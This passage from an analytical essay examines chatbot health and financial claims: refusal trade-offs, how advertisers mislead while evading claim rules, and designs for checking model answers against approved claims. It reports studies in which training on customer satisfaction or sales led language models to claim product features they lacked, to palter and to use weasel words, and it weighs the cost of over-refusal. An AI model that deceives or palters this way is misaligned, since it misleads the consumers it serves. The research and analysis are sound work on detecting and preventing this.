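The restriction prevents 90 wrong answers but also blocks 260 right ones, nearly three for each wrong answer prevented. That trade-off could be worthwhile for questions about overdoses but not for questions about which foods contain fibre.

Suppose 200 of the 260 lost answers involve claims missing from a compulsory list. The rule itself forbids those, so anyone who objects would need to get the list changed. The other 60 might be answers that the rule allows but the company blocks because it fears a penalty or doesn't want to pay for checking. Only these are a chilling effect, and clearer rules or protection for careful companies might recover them. For instance, if a company blocks every question about pregnancy, its chatbot will withhold warnings that appear in the drug's own approved labelling.

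Counting only refusals would miss some of the useful information that the rules suppress. American food advertisers seem to have switched to vaguer claims when specific ones became risky, and a chatbot could do the same by telling everyone to ask a doctor. Testers should count such a reply as a refusal if the user needed a fact that the chatbot could have given. They should judge each answer by the evidence available at the time and repeat the test as the evidence changes, since an answer about aspirin that looked right in 1989 could be wrong for many patients now.

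Testers should also report results separately for different groups of users. In the cereal study, advertising most helped the people whom other sources had reached least, so similar people may lose most when a chatbot declines to answer. A doctor can look up the trial, but a patient who can't easily see a doctor may rely on a worse source than the chatbot.

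## How misleading messages get past claim rules

Rules on claims work best against false sentences, but many of the documented cases of misleading messages don't contain one. A company that wants buyers to believe something it can't support can imply the claim, let somebody else make it, make it with a disclaimer, or switch to a similar claim that faces lighter rules.

### Accurate statements that leave a false impression

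In a television advertisement for Tremfya, a drug for inflammatory bowel disease, Johnson & Johnson told viewers that about one in two patients were in remission after one year and after two. The figure came from a real study, but according to Covington & Burling's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026), the FDA objected that only patients who had responded within 12 weeks could enter it, and about 38% to 39% of patients had not. If half of the remaining 61% or so reached remission, and none of the slower responders did so later, then roughly 31% of the people who started the drug reached remission.

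Vague words can widen a claim in the same way. Sobi advertised Vonjo, a drug for a bone marrow cancer, for adults with "low" platelet counts. The drug is approved only for counts below 50 billion per litre. Normal counts start at about 150 billion, so a patient with 120 billion also has a low count but falls outside the approved use.

Images can imply claims too. In an advertisement for Vyvgart Hytrulo, a golfer says he can take his weekly injection in about 30 seconds. The injection itself may be that quick, but under the approved instructions, patients must first let the drug warm up for 30 minutes on a clean, flat surface. The FDA thought the advertisement made treatment look much easier than it is.

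The FDA objected to the Ozempic video's comparison with rivals, which credited the drug with the most approved uses in its class. It also said that viewers would think every adult with type 2 diabetes qualified for all of those uses, although two of them require heart disease or kidney disease as well. The full conditions appeared on screen, but the agency judged that this didn't correct the impression left by the voiceover. It also objected to the clothes, because the actor playing Ozempic wore bright orange and the actor playing its rivals wore dull grey.

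Industry lawyers think the FDA now reads too much into advertisements. The FDA decided that "live lighter", used to advertise the Wegovy pill, implied more weight loss than rival drugs produce. Sheppard Mullin's *What to Watch* (2026) calls this a "head-scratcher", since people who lose weight do live lighter. The law firm Sidley doubts that the FDA has evidence for its views on the tone and shirt colours in advertisements.

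The Tremfya objection is stronger than the one about shirts because anyone can check it with arithmetic, while the shirt objection is a guess about how viewers think. The FDA could test that guess by showing some people the video with both actors in the same colour and comparing their beliefs about the drugs with those of people who saw the original. A text chatbot doesn't show actors, but it could easily repeat the "one in two" figure to someone deciding whether to start Tremfya.

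### Switching to a claim with lighter rules

An American supplement company can't advertise that its pills prevent heart attacks unless the FDA has reviewed the evidence, but it can print "supports heart health" without that review because the phrase mentions no disease.

Shoppers often don't see the difference. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, randomly assigned 2,239 American adults to one of four fish oil labels. The share who thought the product would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack was:

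| Label | Thought it would reduce heart attack risk |
|---|---|
| No health claim | 53.9% |
| "Supports heart health" | 62.5% |
| "May reduce risk of coronary heart disease", with the FDA's qualification on the back | 60.3% |

Large trials have mostly found that fish oil supplements don't prevent heart attacks. A vague phrase persuaded people at least as well as a regulated claim about disease, so a company loses little by switching to the vague phrase.

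A second survey of 2,164 people used an invented supplement, Viadin H, so nobody would already have an opinion of it. About 40% of those who saw a heart-related label thought it would reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with about 22% of those who saw a brain-related label. The labels made no difference to beliefs about cancer or osteoporosis, which suggests that people were responding to the words and not just assuming supplements are good for everything. However, the survey measured beliefs rather than purchases. Most people who saw the fish oil label also expected a benefit even when none was mentioned on it.

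A drug company can also avoid most of the FDA's rules by advertising a disease without naming its drug. The makers of AndroGel, a testosterone gel, ran a campaign called "Is It Low T?" that asked men about symptoms such as tiredness and low mood and sent them to an online quiz. The FDA had approved testosterone drugs only for men whose low levels came from particular medical conditions. In 2015 it required the labels to state that nobody had established the drugs' benefit and safety for low testosterone caused by ageing.

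A company can get around claim rules by replacing a forbidden claim with a vague one that people understand in the same way. EU law partly prevents this for food by allowing references to general benefits, such as "good for your heart", only alongside a specific authorised claim. A chatbot limited to approved claims would need a similar rule, or it could replace every forbidden claim with a vague equivalent.

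### Using a less regulated speaker

Telehealth companies sell prescription drugs online, including pharmacy-mixed copies that the FDA has not approved. In September 2025 the FDA told one of them, Hims, in a letter that its claims implied its weight-loss drugs were the same as an approved product. Hims replied that it tells customers on its website that the FDA has not approved or evaluated these treatments. Fortune (2025) described the letter as the agency's first attempt to police such platforms directly, after they had argued for years that drug advertising rules didn't apply to them. Sidley, a law firm whose clients include drug companies, complains that manufacturers of approved drugs still face closer scrutiny than sellers of the copies. The complaint is plausible, because a rule that binds only the manufacturer gives other sellers an advantage.

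Promotional claims can also come from a television programme. The FDA (2025) treated an Oprah Winfrey special on weight loss as drug promotion and sent warning letters to Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly, whose drugs were discussed on it by two doctors who were paid consultants. Levy and Wicks found this the most worrying part of the crackdown, because it could make companies responsible for programmes that other people produce. But if the FDA ignored paid consultants, companies could avoid the rules by paying someone else to talk.

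British law on financial promotions already covers influencers, but they are much harder to supervise than authorised firms. According to FCA figures in Lewis Silkin's *FCA cracks down on illegal finfluencers* (2024), nearly two-thirds of people aged 18 to 29 follow social media influencers, and 74% of those followers trust their advice.

The FCA's best-known convictions took years to obtain. In February 2026 a London court sentenced seven influencers, with 4.5 million Instagram followers between them, who had pleaded guilty to promoting an unauthorised foreign exchange trading scheme. The FCA's *Influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions* lists two discharges without a fine and five fines, ranging from £600 to £3,750 for the reality television star Lauren Goodger. The seven also had to pay about £14,400 in costs, roughly twice the total fines. Mondaq's *Victims of finfluencers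 short changed by paltry fines for unauthorised financial ads* calls the penalties "derisory" and notes that the posts dated from 2018 to 2020.

The FCA has said that 80% of customers lose money on contracts for difference, the kind of product involved. If just one follower in 1,000 had lost £100, the losses would total £450,000, more than 60 times the fines.

Other cases are still open or have no reported outcome. In June 2025 the FCA led an operation by nine regulators in six countries that resulted in arrests and more than 650 requests to take down posts and websites, according to Lewis Silkin's *First court appearance for three finfluencers charged in FCA-led global crackdown* (2025). Three British influencers charged in the operation pleaded not guilty that September. Foreign companies are even harder to act against. In late 2025 the FCA sued HTX, an overseas crypto exchange, accusing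 it of advertising illegally to people in Britain. A British court has limited power over a company with no staff or assets in the country.

### Adding a disclaimer

The makers of the bladder cancer drug Anktiva reported on a website that 84% of patients who responded to it still had their bladders after 36 months. The study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many would have kept their bladders without the drug. The website disclosed this limitation in a footnote, but the FDA decided that the claim was still misleading.

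Experiments mostly support the FDA's scepticism about disclaimers. American courts have pushed the agency to allow claims with disclaimers instead of banning them. In *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts*, two FDA researchers, Derby and Levy (2005), tested whether disclaimers work by showing food labels to 1,920 shoppers in five American malls. The claims included one that omega-3 fats may reduce the risk of heart disease and one that selenium may reduce the risk of cancer. Shoppers rated how certain the science was on a scale from 1 to 7.

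Some labels described the evidence in words, from "promising but not conclusive" down to "very limited and preliminary", but shoppers did not rate the science as less certain when the wording got weaker. Other labels graded the evidence from B down to D, with an A reserved for claims that needed no disclaimer. Shoppers put these grades in the right order, but they thought the omega-3 claim with a B and the selenium claim with a C were more certain than the same claims with no disclaimer. Derby and Levy suggest that shoppers already had a low opinion of ordinary health claims, so even a C looked like an endorsement.

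A second FDA experiment, *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, tested claims about olive oil, omega-3 fats and green tea. Disclaimers for the weakest evidence lowered people's ratings of the science, but disclaimers for moderately good evidence often did not. When claims carried letter grades, people again thought products with a B or C were more likely to prevent disease than products with an unqualified claim.

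Other research also suggests that disclaimers do little to help consumers. In an industry survey cited in Packaging World's *FTC criticizes health claims*, only 22% of consumers could put the FDA's disclaimers in the right order. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* describes a review of 11 studies in which people mostly ignored the standard notice that the FDA has not evaluated a supplement's claims. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, found no evidence that mandatory disclaimers help consumers. The FDA is considering letting supplement makers repeat the standard notice less often on packaging, and this evidence suggests that shoppers would lose little.

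Derby and Levy's results also suggest that explaining the evidence properly may not keep a chatbot from misleading people. Some of their shoppers read a one-page summary of the science before seeing a label. Even when the summary stressed major weaknesses in the evidence, these shoppers were no less certain of the science than people who had seen only an unqualified claim. One of the wordings that failed, "Promising but not conclusive scientific evidence suggests...", is also very close to how chatbots hedge.

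These experiments tested whether people can judge degrees of scientific certainty, which are hard to convey. The disclaimer the FCA wants from chatbot companies could be much simpler, for instance that the user will get no compensation if the answer is wrong. People may well understand that better, if they notice it.

### Whether AI systems mislead in the same ways

An AI system can learn to mislead people without being told to if its training rewards answers that people like and people prefer some misleading answers to honest ones.

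In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this in a simulated shop. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for whether it is true. A customer who could see only the prices asked an AI assistant for a product with a certain feature, such as 5G. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest product. They compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training on feedback about customers' immediate satisfaction.

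| What the assistant's information showed | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training had not simply erased the information. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities it gave each option as a measure of its beliefs. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the size of the correlation between those probabilities and what the model told customers. An index of 0 means the two are perfectly correlated, and 1 means they are uncorrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29.

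A rule against unsupported claims would catch the false answers in the table. It would be less effective against paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as when an assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risk. Paltering also became more common after training, and each instance did more harm. Liang and colleagues estimated that paltering reduced the value customers got from their purchases by 0.49 points before training and 0.89 after, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same, at 0.58 before and 0.53 after. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, so customer ratings would not have alerted the company to a problem.

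Vague qualifiers such as "some experts say", which the paper calls weasel words, also became more common after training, but they no longer had a measurable effect on purchases. They were most frequent in politics, where GPT-4o-mini used them in 91% of its answers to one set of questions about conspiracy theories. When the researchers told assistants to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, as a bank's or pharmacy's chatbot does, all the forms of misleading language increased.

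The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to current chatbots. The training experiments used small, older models and rewarded immediate satisfaction, while developers today also train for accuracy. Another AI model did most of the judging. It agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with each other about what counted as misleading. A regulator would face the same disagreement if it tried to penalise paltering.

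In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches. Each model wrote pairs of pitches for 1,024 electronic products from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches in each pair, and the researchers trained the model on the winning ones. In one version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

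With the comments included, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56% of the time. Real people chose them in 520 of 925 comparisons, almost the same rate. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In one pitch, the model described a watch case as having a "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description didn't mention silicone.

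The abstract calls this a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is correct but sounds worse than it is. On 1,024 test products, the increase is from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27, which could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs it with a 6.3% gain in sales from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For the second model, Qwen, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, but the training hardly improved its sales.

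The evidence is stronger across the whole study, which also covered election messages and social media posts. Harmful content increased after training in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. False information rose most in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but it fell in Llama's. Competition for an audience can therefore make a model less truthful, but it doesn't always, and the effect on sales pitches was small.

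The watch case pitch from the other training method promised "high-quality materials" instead of silicone. A check against approved claims would catch the silicone claim but might well let the vaguer promise through. To discourage vaguer pitches, developers would also need to test what customers believe after reading a pitch, and penalise pitches that create false beliefs.

### When people refused by one service ask another

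Restricting one chatbot does little good if its users take the same questions elsewhere. In the invented example of 1,000 health questions, an unrestricted chatbot gave 100 wrong answers, while a restricted one gave 10 and declined 350 questions. Declining those 350 questions prevented 90 wrong answers. If everyone the restricted chatbot turned away asked the unrestricted one instead, they would get those 90 wrong answers along with 260 right ones. If half of them did, the restriction would prevent about 45 errors.

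Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but it takes only a few seconds and usually costs nothing, and a general-purpose chatbot will often give the answer. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024; journal version 2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama-3, neither of which the FDA had authorised as a medical device. Both models were told to stay within the agency's guidance on software that doesn't need authorisation, but they readily gave the kind of medical decision support that does need it, across a range of scenarios. Newer models follow instructions better, but most general-purpose chatbots have no instruction to avoid such advice.

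Chatbots have also mostly stopped adding warnings to medical answers. Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, and fewer than 1% did in 2025. Disclaimers work poorly, so this change may not have harmed many people directly. But it is odd that companies disclaim medical use in their terms while their chatbots answer medical questions without any warning.

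A restricted service can reduce displacement by offering more than a refusal. For example, a drug company's chatbot that can't discuss an unapproved use could connect the user to a pharmacist. A regulator could also apply the same standard to every chatbot that answers health questions, although the First Amendment makes that difficult in the United States.

### Advertisements inside chatbots

Advertising lets companies legally appear next to answers that they couldn't give themselves. The advertisements must follow the usual rules. British advertisers must make sure people can recognise their advertisements as advertising, and the FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if people mistake it for independent content. The FDA has applied its drug rules even to very short formats. In 2009 it objected to sponsored search links from 14 drug companies because the links included the drugs' uses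 but left out their risks.

When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also said it would not show them near sensitive topics such as health and politics. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them.

Labels matter because people are bad at spotting advertising in a conversation. Brian Tang and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use chatbots with no advertising, with labelled advertising or with unlabelled advertising woven into the answers. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and rated answers containing unlabelled advertisements more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative.

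Even a clearly labelled advertisement can mislead when it appears beside a chatbot's answer. American rules let companies run "reminder" advertisements for most drugs, which name the drug without mentioning its use and don't have to list its risks. Suppose a chatbot says a drug works well for migraine, and a reminder advertisement for that drug appears underneath. The user has seen what amounts to a complete drug advertisement without the risks, even though the company has made no claim and the chatbot isn't selling anything. The FDA could prevent this by judging the answer and the advertisement together whenever a company pays to appear beside answers about a condition that its drug treats.

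## Can a language model be held to approved claims?

A developer can guarantee that a chatbot sends only approved text by preventing its language model from writing any of it. Giving the model more freedom to write lets the chatbot answer more questions but weakens the guarantee. The four main designs, from least to most freedom, are fixed scripts, approved answers returned word for word, generated answers with a quote for every claim, and freely written answers that software checks afterwards against a claim library.

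### Fixed scripts

The oldest chatbots matched a user's words against a list of patterns and returned a prewritten reply. In *Lighthouse*, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) call these systems "answer-closed". They behave predictably on the questions their writers expected but can do little with others. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), which compares designs for health chatbots under EU medical device law, notes that experts can review and document every scripted reply before release. Using a script doesn't exempt a chatbot from that law, because whether the law applies depends on the product having a medical purpose, not on how it works.

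Scripts become impractical when answers depend on combinations. A pharmacy that sells 200 medicines would need 19,900 replies to cover every pair a customer might take together.

Aydin and colleagues are trying a compromise in an assistant for exploring civil rights archives in South Carolina. The assistant combines scripted answers that experts have vetted with a language model that can handle other questions. They plan for it to learn which to use by weighing the likely benefit of an answer against its risk.

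### Approved answers, word for word

Search software can handle more varied questions than a script and still send only approved text. In *Staged Linguistic Seeding*, Yoon and Park (2026) describe a customer service system that works this way, which they tested on material from a car business and an electronics business. For each query, the system sends the best match from 319 approved answers unchanged, asks the caller to clarify, declines to answer, or passes the call to a person.

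The hard part is matching a caller's question to the right approved answer. A caller who asks how to set their GPS "to get there" needs the answer to "where is the showroom?", although the two questions have no significant word in common. With one official question stored for each answer, the software ranked the right answer first for only about 60% of test queries. Staff then broke the official questions into parts, which a language model recombined in advance into thousands of other phrasings. That raised the figure to 88% for electronics and 93% for cars. The test queries came from the same process as the stored phrasings, so real callers would probably get worse results.

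When the software picks the wrong answer, the caller receives approved text about something else. This could be dangerous in medicine. A parent who asks about a child's dose might get the approved answer for adults, which is accurate but gives the wrong dose for a child.

Limiting the system to approved answers stops it from making things up. Yoon and Park gave two small language models the correct source material for 136 queries and let them write their own answers. An AI judge found unsupported content in 7.4% of one model's answers and 13.2% of the other's. The approved answers contained the information callers needed about as often as the generated ones.

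Many queries have no suitable approved answer. Under Yoon and Park's labelling rules, 59% of the 6,000 real queries in a log needed something other than a direct answer, usually a clarifying question. To illustrate the trade-off, Yoon and Park assume that a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a clarifying question. The system should then answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 5%. Its average error rate was 7% to 12%, so it should ask for clarification whenever the match is no better than average.

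### A quote for every claim

A language model can also write its own sentences and quote a passage from an approved document for each claim. Ordinary software can check the quotation by searching the document for it. Checking that the passage supports the claim is much harder.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested fourteen models from six companies on 222 clinical questions. The source material was four American guidelines on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. An AI model wrote the questions from particular sections of the guidelines, so each question had an answer in the material. Every model received the same retrieved sections and wrote two or three sentences with quotes. The researchers then checked each answer in steps:

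1. Software removed the quotes and split the answer into sentences, and an AI model picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim.
2. Software checked that each claim had a quote and that the quote appeared in the cited section. It allowed small differences, such as capital letters or an ellipsis.
3. An AI judge received the question, the claim and its quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

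As a final step, a working chatbot would release the claims that passed, rewrite or delete those that failed, and decline to answer if too little was left.

Eleven of the fourteen models attached an exact quote to more than 90% of their claims. The quotes fully supported fewer claims, from 13.2% for the weakest model to 78.3% for the best. The table covers eight of the fourteen models and gives percentages of each model's claims.

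| Model | With an exact quote | Fully supported by its quotes | Fully supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
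| gpt-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

In most of the cases that fell short, the quote supported only part of the claim. In one answer, claude-opus-5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote supported the drug, the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks. The judge found that quotes contradicted the claim in only two of about 7,000 cases.

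In the second search, an AI model looked for the missing detail in the guideline sections that the first model had already received. For most models, this search found a suitable passage more than nine times in ten. So claude-opus-5 usually had support for its claims but didn't quote enough of it, and its low figure doesn't mean that it invented most of them. Software confirmed that the recovered passages were genuine, but the judgment that they completed the claims came from a single AI model.

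Exaggerating a claim is more serious than leaving out a detail. A model may turn "should" into "must", or apply advice for people with diabetes to everyone. A drug company that exaggerated in this way would risk a letter from the FDA. For gpt-5.4, the judge found 23 exaggerations of strength or scope among 536 claims, or about 4%.

The instructions made a large difference. The original prompt asked for a short passage. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for one that supports every point of the claim, gpt-5.4's score rose from 75.6% to 88.2% and claude-opus-5's from 37.1% to 54.0%, though gpt-4.1-mini's fell. Newer models may well do better still.

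The scores also depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with the main AI judge about 90% of the time. But while the main judge found full support for 77% of the claims that gpt-5.4 had backed with a quote, a stricter AI judge found full support for only 64%. A regulator that set a minimum score would also have to specify the judge.

Even full support doesn't make a claim correct, since the guideline may be out of date.

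### How errors add up over a long answer

One unsupported claim can spoil an otherwise good answer. Suppose gpt-5.4 writes an answer with eight claims, and each claim independently has a 75.6% chance of being fully supported. The chance that all eight are fully supported is 0.756⁸, or about 11%. With the better prompt, the chance for each claim rises to 88.2%, and the chance for all eight is 0.882⁸, or about 37%. For nine in ten such answers to be fully supported, each claim would need about a 98.7% chance.

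The errors are probably not independent. Support fell as sentences got longer, so an answer full of long sentences is likely to contain several failures. Some of the weaker models put all their quotes at the end of an answer or left them out, which left most of the answer's claims unsupported. If the source covers a question badly, that can also affect every claim in the answer.

When unsupported claims cluster in some answers, more of the other answers have none. The share of eight-claim answers with full support would then be between 11% and 75.6%, reaching the upper figure only if every answer were either fully supported or fully unsupported. The experiment doesn't show where in that range longer answers would fall, because its answers were much shorter, averaging about 2.4 claims for gpt-5.4.

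A developer can avoid some of this problem by keeping answers short. A chatbot that replies with one well-supported sentence and offers more on request has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that writes a page.

### Checking a free answer against a claim library

The freest design lets the model draft whatever it likes, and the checks come before the user receives the draft. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a medical system that works in this way, tracing each claim in a draft to a source and correcting the ones that fail. With a claim library, the steps would be:

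1. Split the draft into claims that someone could check separately.
2. Find the closest approved claims in the library, with their conditions of use.
3. Judge whether an approved claim covers each drafted one.
4. Release the draft if everything passes, rewrite the parts that fail and check them again, or decline.

Splitting a draft into claims includes rewriting sentences that depend on context. For example, a draft about two migraine drugs might end, "It works faster, too," which nobody can check without the earlier text. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a language model to replace pronouns with names, restore missing times, causes and comparisons, and add any other context the claim needs. The model might rewrite the example as "Drug A relieves migraine faster than Drug B", which the checker can look up.

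It is also unclear how finely a program should split a sentence into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This divides naturally into one claim about each state, but a program could also extract "California exists". Smaller claims don't reliably make checking more accurate, and they can lose conditions. For example, a program might shorten a claim about adults who already take another medicine to "this drug reduces seizures". *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the field, found no criterion that guarantees a claim stays true when a program divides it.

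*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of the judging step. Its program listens to a conversation and checks claims about traffic law or allergies against official texts. The same method could check a chatbot's draft. A small language model restates the claim as a plain rule, picks one of five retrieved rules or none, copies out the deciding words, and marks the claim and the retrieved rule as the same, different or unrelated. Ordinary code turns that mark into a verdict of supported, contradicted or not covered. The model can't cite a rule that the search didn't retrieve.

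The researchers counted a serious error whenever the program called a true claim false or a false one true. On 141 traffic claims, the program made 5 serious errors, while the same model made 20 from memory. The model made 13 when it had the retrieved rules but gave its verdict directly, mostly because it misread sentences containing words such as "can't" or "only". The program's overall accuracy was 80.1% on the traffic claims and 87.8% on 148 allergy claims, where it again made 5 serious errors, compared with 20 from memory. The researchers wrote the test claims themselves, so real speech would probably be harder.

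The program could quote the correct rule and still reach the wrong verdict. It accepted a claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour while quoting a rule that sets it at 15. Code that compares the two numbers would catch this mistake. Numerical claims are generally the easiest to check. One system in the *Formal Methods* survey compares financial claims with company filings by exact arithmetic. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

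### Who keeps the library

Some companies already have a claim library. Procter & Gamble, which makes household and beauty products, keeps a log of legally approved claims, each linked to its technical evidence. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Claim Advisor, a tool that searches this log and also drafts new claims. Staff can reuse an approved claim for a similar version of the product or in another sales channel. Claims not in the log need technical tests and legal review before they go on a product.

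Consumer feedback made the tool's claims much more appealing. In the first round of tests, 6 of 30 claims written by people counted as highly appealing. The tool used those results to write 30 claims, and 10 of them counted as highly appealing. After another round of feedback, all 30 did. But the tests didn't measure whether the claims were true, so they don't show how many of the new claims the company could have substantiated. Optimising for appeal could make the lawyers' job harder, since models trained to win customers sometimes misdescribe the product.

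A claim that a shampoo reduces breakage may rest on a test of one formula, and a similar formula could perform differently. For a chatbot to reuse approved claims safely, the library would need to list the exact products each claim covers.

Instead of keeping a library of approved claims, a chatbot company might ask a good model whether each claim is supported. In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) tested seven models on 1,975 authorised health and nutrition claims from the EU and British registers. The models accepted about 97% of the claims in English, but accuracy was lower in some other languages, including about 89% in Persian.

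Those results show very little about whether a model can enforce a register, because Garg and Fetzer left out the rejected claims. A program that accepted everything would have scored 100%. Suppose a model is tested on 500 authorised claims and 2,250 refused ones, which is roughly the balance in the EU's first round of assessment. If it accepted 97% of the authorised claims and a third of the refused ones, it would pass 485 and 750 respectively, so about 60% of the claims it passed would be ones the EU had refused.

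The same seven models did much worse on 9,088 public health claims, some of them false. The best model was wrong about 28% of the time and the weakest about 44%. The comparison is loose because these claims came from news, politics and scientific abstracts. All seven models are now old, and the obvious next experiment is to test current models on both the authorised and the refused claims from the EU register.

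### Does vitamin D stop colds?

One of the authorised claims in the EU register is that vitamin D "contributes to the normal function of the immune system". Suppose a chatbot's library contains this claim but nothing about vitamin D and colds, and a user asks, "Does vitamin D stop colds?"

A model that rewrites the approved sentence in friendlier language can drift a long way in a few small steps:

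| Sentence | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Vitamin D contributes to the normal function of the immune system. | Nothing |
| Vitamin D supports your immune system. | "Normal function" has gone |
| Vitamin D strengthens your immune system. | It now promises an improvement |
| Vitamin D helps your body fight off colds. | It now promises an effect on an illness |

Each sentence is close to the one before it, but the last is a claim nobody has approved. This could easily happen in a long conversation, where the model builds on its own earlier answers. A checker should therefore compare every version with the authorised wording, never with the model's previous paraphrase.

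The model can also imply the unapproved claim without changing a word of the approved one. Suppose it answers, "Vitamin D contributes to the normal function of the immune system. The immune system fights the viruses that cause colds." The first sentence is in the register, and the second is textbook biology, so a checker that checks one sentence at a time would pass both. But most people who had asked whether vitamin D helps with colds would take the answer as a yes. That conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who already gets enough vitamin D may gain nothing from taking more.

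Stricter logical checks would not solve the problem. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that a claim that follows logically from true premises can still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. The vitamin D answer never states the false conclusion, so a program that checks the text cannot catch it.

Returning the authorised sentence word for word doesn't help either, because a sentence that describes a vitamin on a packet sounds like "yes" when it answers a question about colds. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The register entry exists and supports the authorised claim, but it is not adequate for someone asking about colds.

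A better checker would evaluate the question and the answer together. It would identify what a reasonable person would conclude from the exchange, write that down as a claim ("Vitamin D stops colds"), and look for it in the library. If the claim wasn't there, the checker would make the chatbot reply with something like "I have no approved claim that vitamin D prevents colds. The approved claim is only that it contributes to the normal function of the immune system." This would automate the FTC's net impression test, but it depends on a language model correctly predicting what people will infer, and the experiments on quotes and claim checking did not measure how well models do that.

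### What it costs to decline

A system that answers only when it has approved support will refuse some good questions. Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) measured this for financial calculations in *VerifiQuant*. Their system has a library of 250 formulas, each with its required inputs, limits and conventions, such as whether an interest rate is a percentage or a decimal. It calculates an answer only if the question passes all the checks for one of the formulas.

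The test of VerifiQuant used 250 valid questions and 80 trap questions that had no legitimate answer, for instance because an input was missing or impossible. One trap changed a share's previous price to $2.50, and the systems without enforced limits reported a weekly gain of 6,500%. VerifiQuant stopped because the formula's entry flags any change above 200%.

| System | Gave a number for a trap question | Gave a number for a valid question |
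|---|---|---|
| Same formulas, no checks | 48.8% | 99.2% |
| Same types of check, written into the model's instructions | 27.5% | 92.9% |
| VerifiQuant | 10.4% | 84.0% |

Telling the model about the checks helped, but requiring it to pass them one at a time helped much more. That requirement also reduced coverage on valid questions by about 15 points and did not improve accuracy on those questions.

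Whether this is a good trade depends on how often people ask bad questions. If 1 question in 100 is bad, VerifiQuant prevents about 38 false answers in 10,000 questions and loses about 1,500 valid ones, or 39 valid answers lost for each false one prevented. If half the questions are bad, it prevents 1,920 false answers and loses 760 valid ones.

VerifiQuant did badly on questions outside its library. The researchers removed most of the formulas and asked 199 questions whose formula was missing. VerifiQuant declined 88.9% of them and answered 7.0% correctly, while the system without checks answered 95.0% correctly, using what the model had learned in training. VerifiQuant answered 4.0% wrongly and the system without checks 4.5%, so declining so many questions prevented very few errors. This is good evidence against making a general-purpose chatbot answer only from a list, at least for calculations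 that models already do well. It is weaker evidence about drug claims, where models may recall facts less reliably.

Forcha and colleagues found a milder version of the same trade-off. Their program gave a definite verdict on 72% of the traffic claims and returned "not covered" for the rest. "Not covered" was correct for 16 claims, but the rules did answer another 23. The program made 8 fewer serious errors than the model made when giving verdicts directly, but it caught 39 of the 59 false claims instead of 45. A larger model was more accurate overall and made a larger number of serious errors, because it gave verdicts more often.

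A chatbot can also decline to answer when its own confidence is low, without a library of approved claims. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the information a question required, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average was at least 0.9. On 817 multiple-choice questions designed to expose common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6% of the questions. But Şenol classed about two-thirds of the refusals as lost value, so the method gave up roughly two useful answers for each error it avoided. A confident model can also be wrong, and a company could not use the model's confidence as evidence to the FTC that a claim is true.

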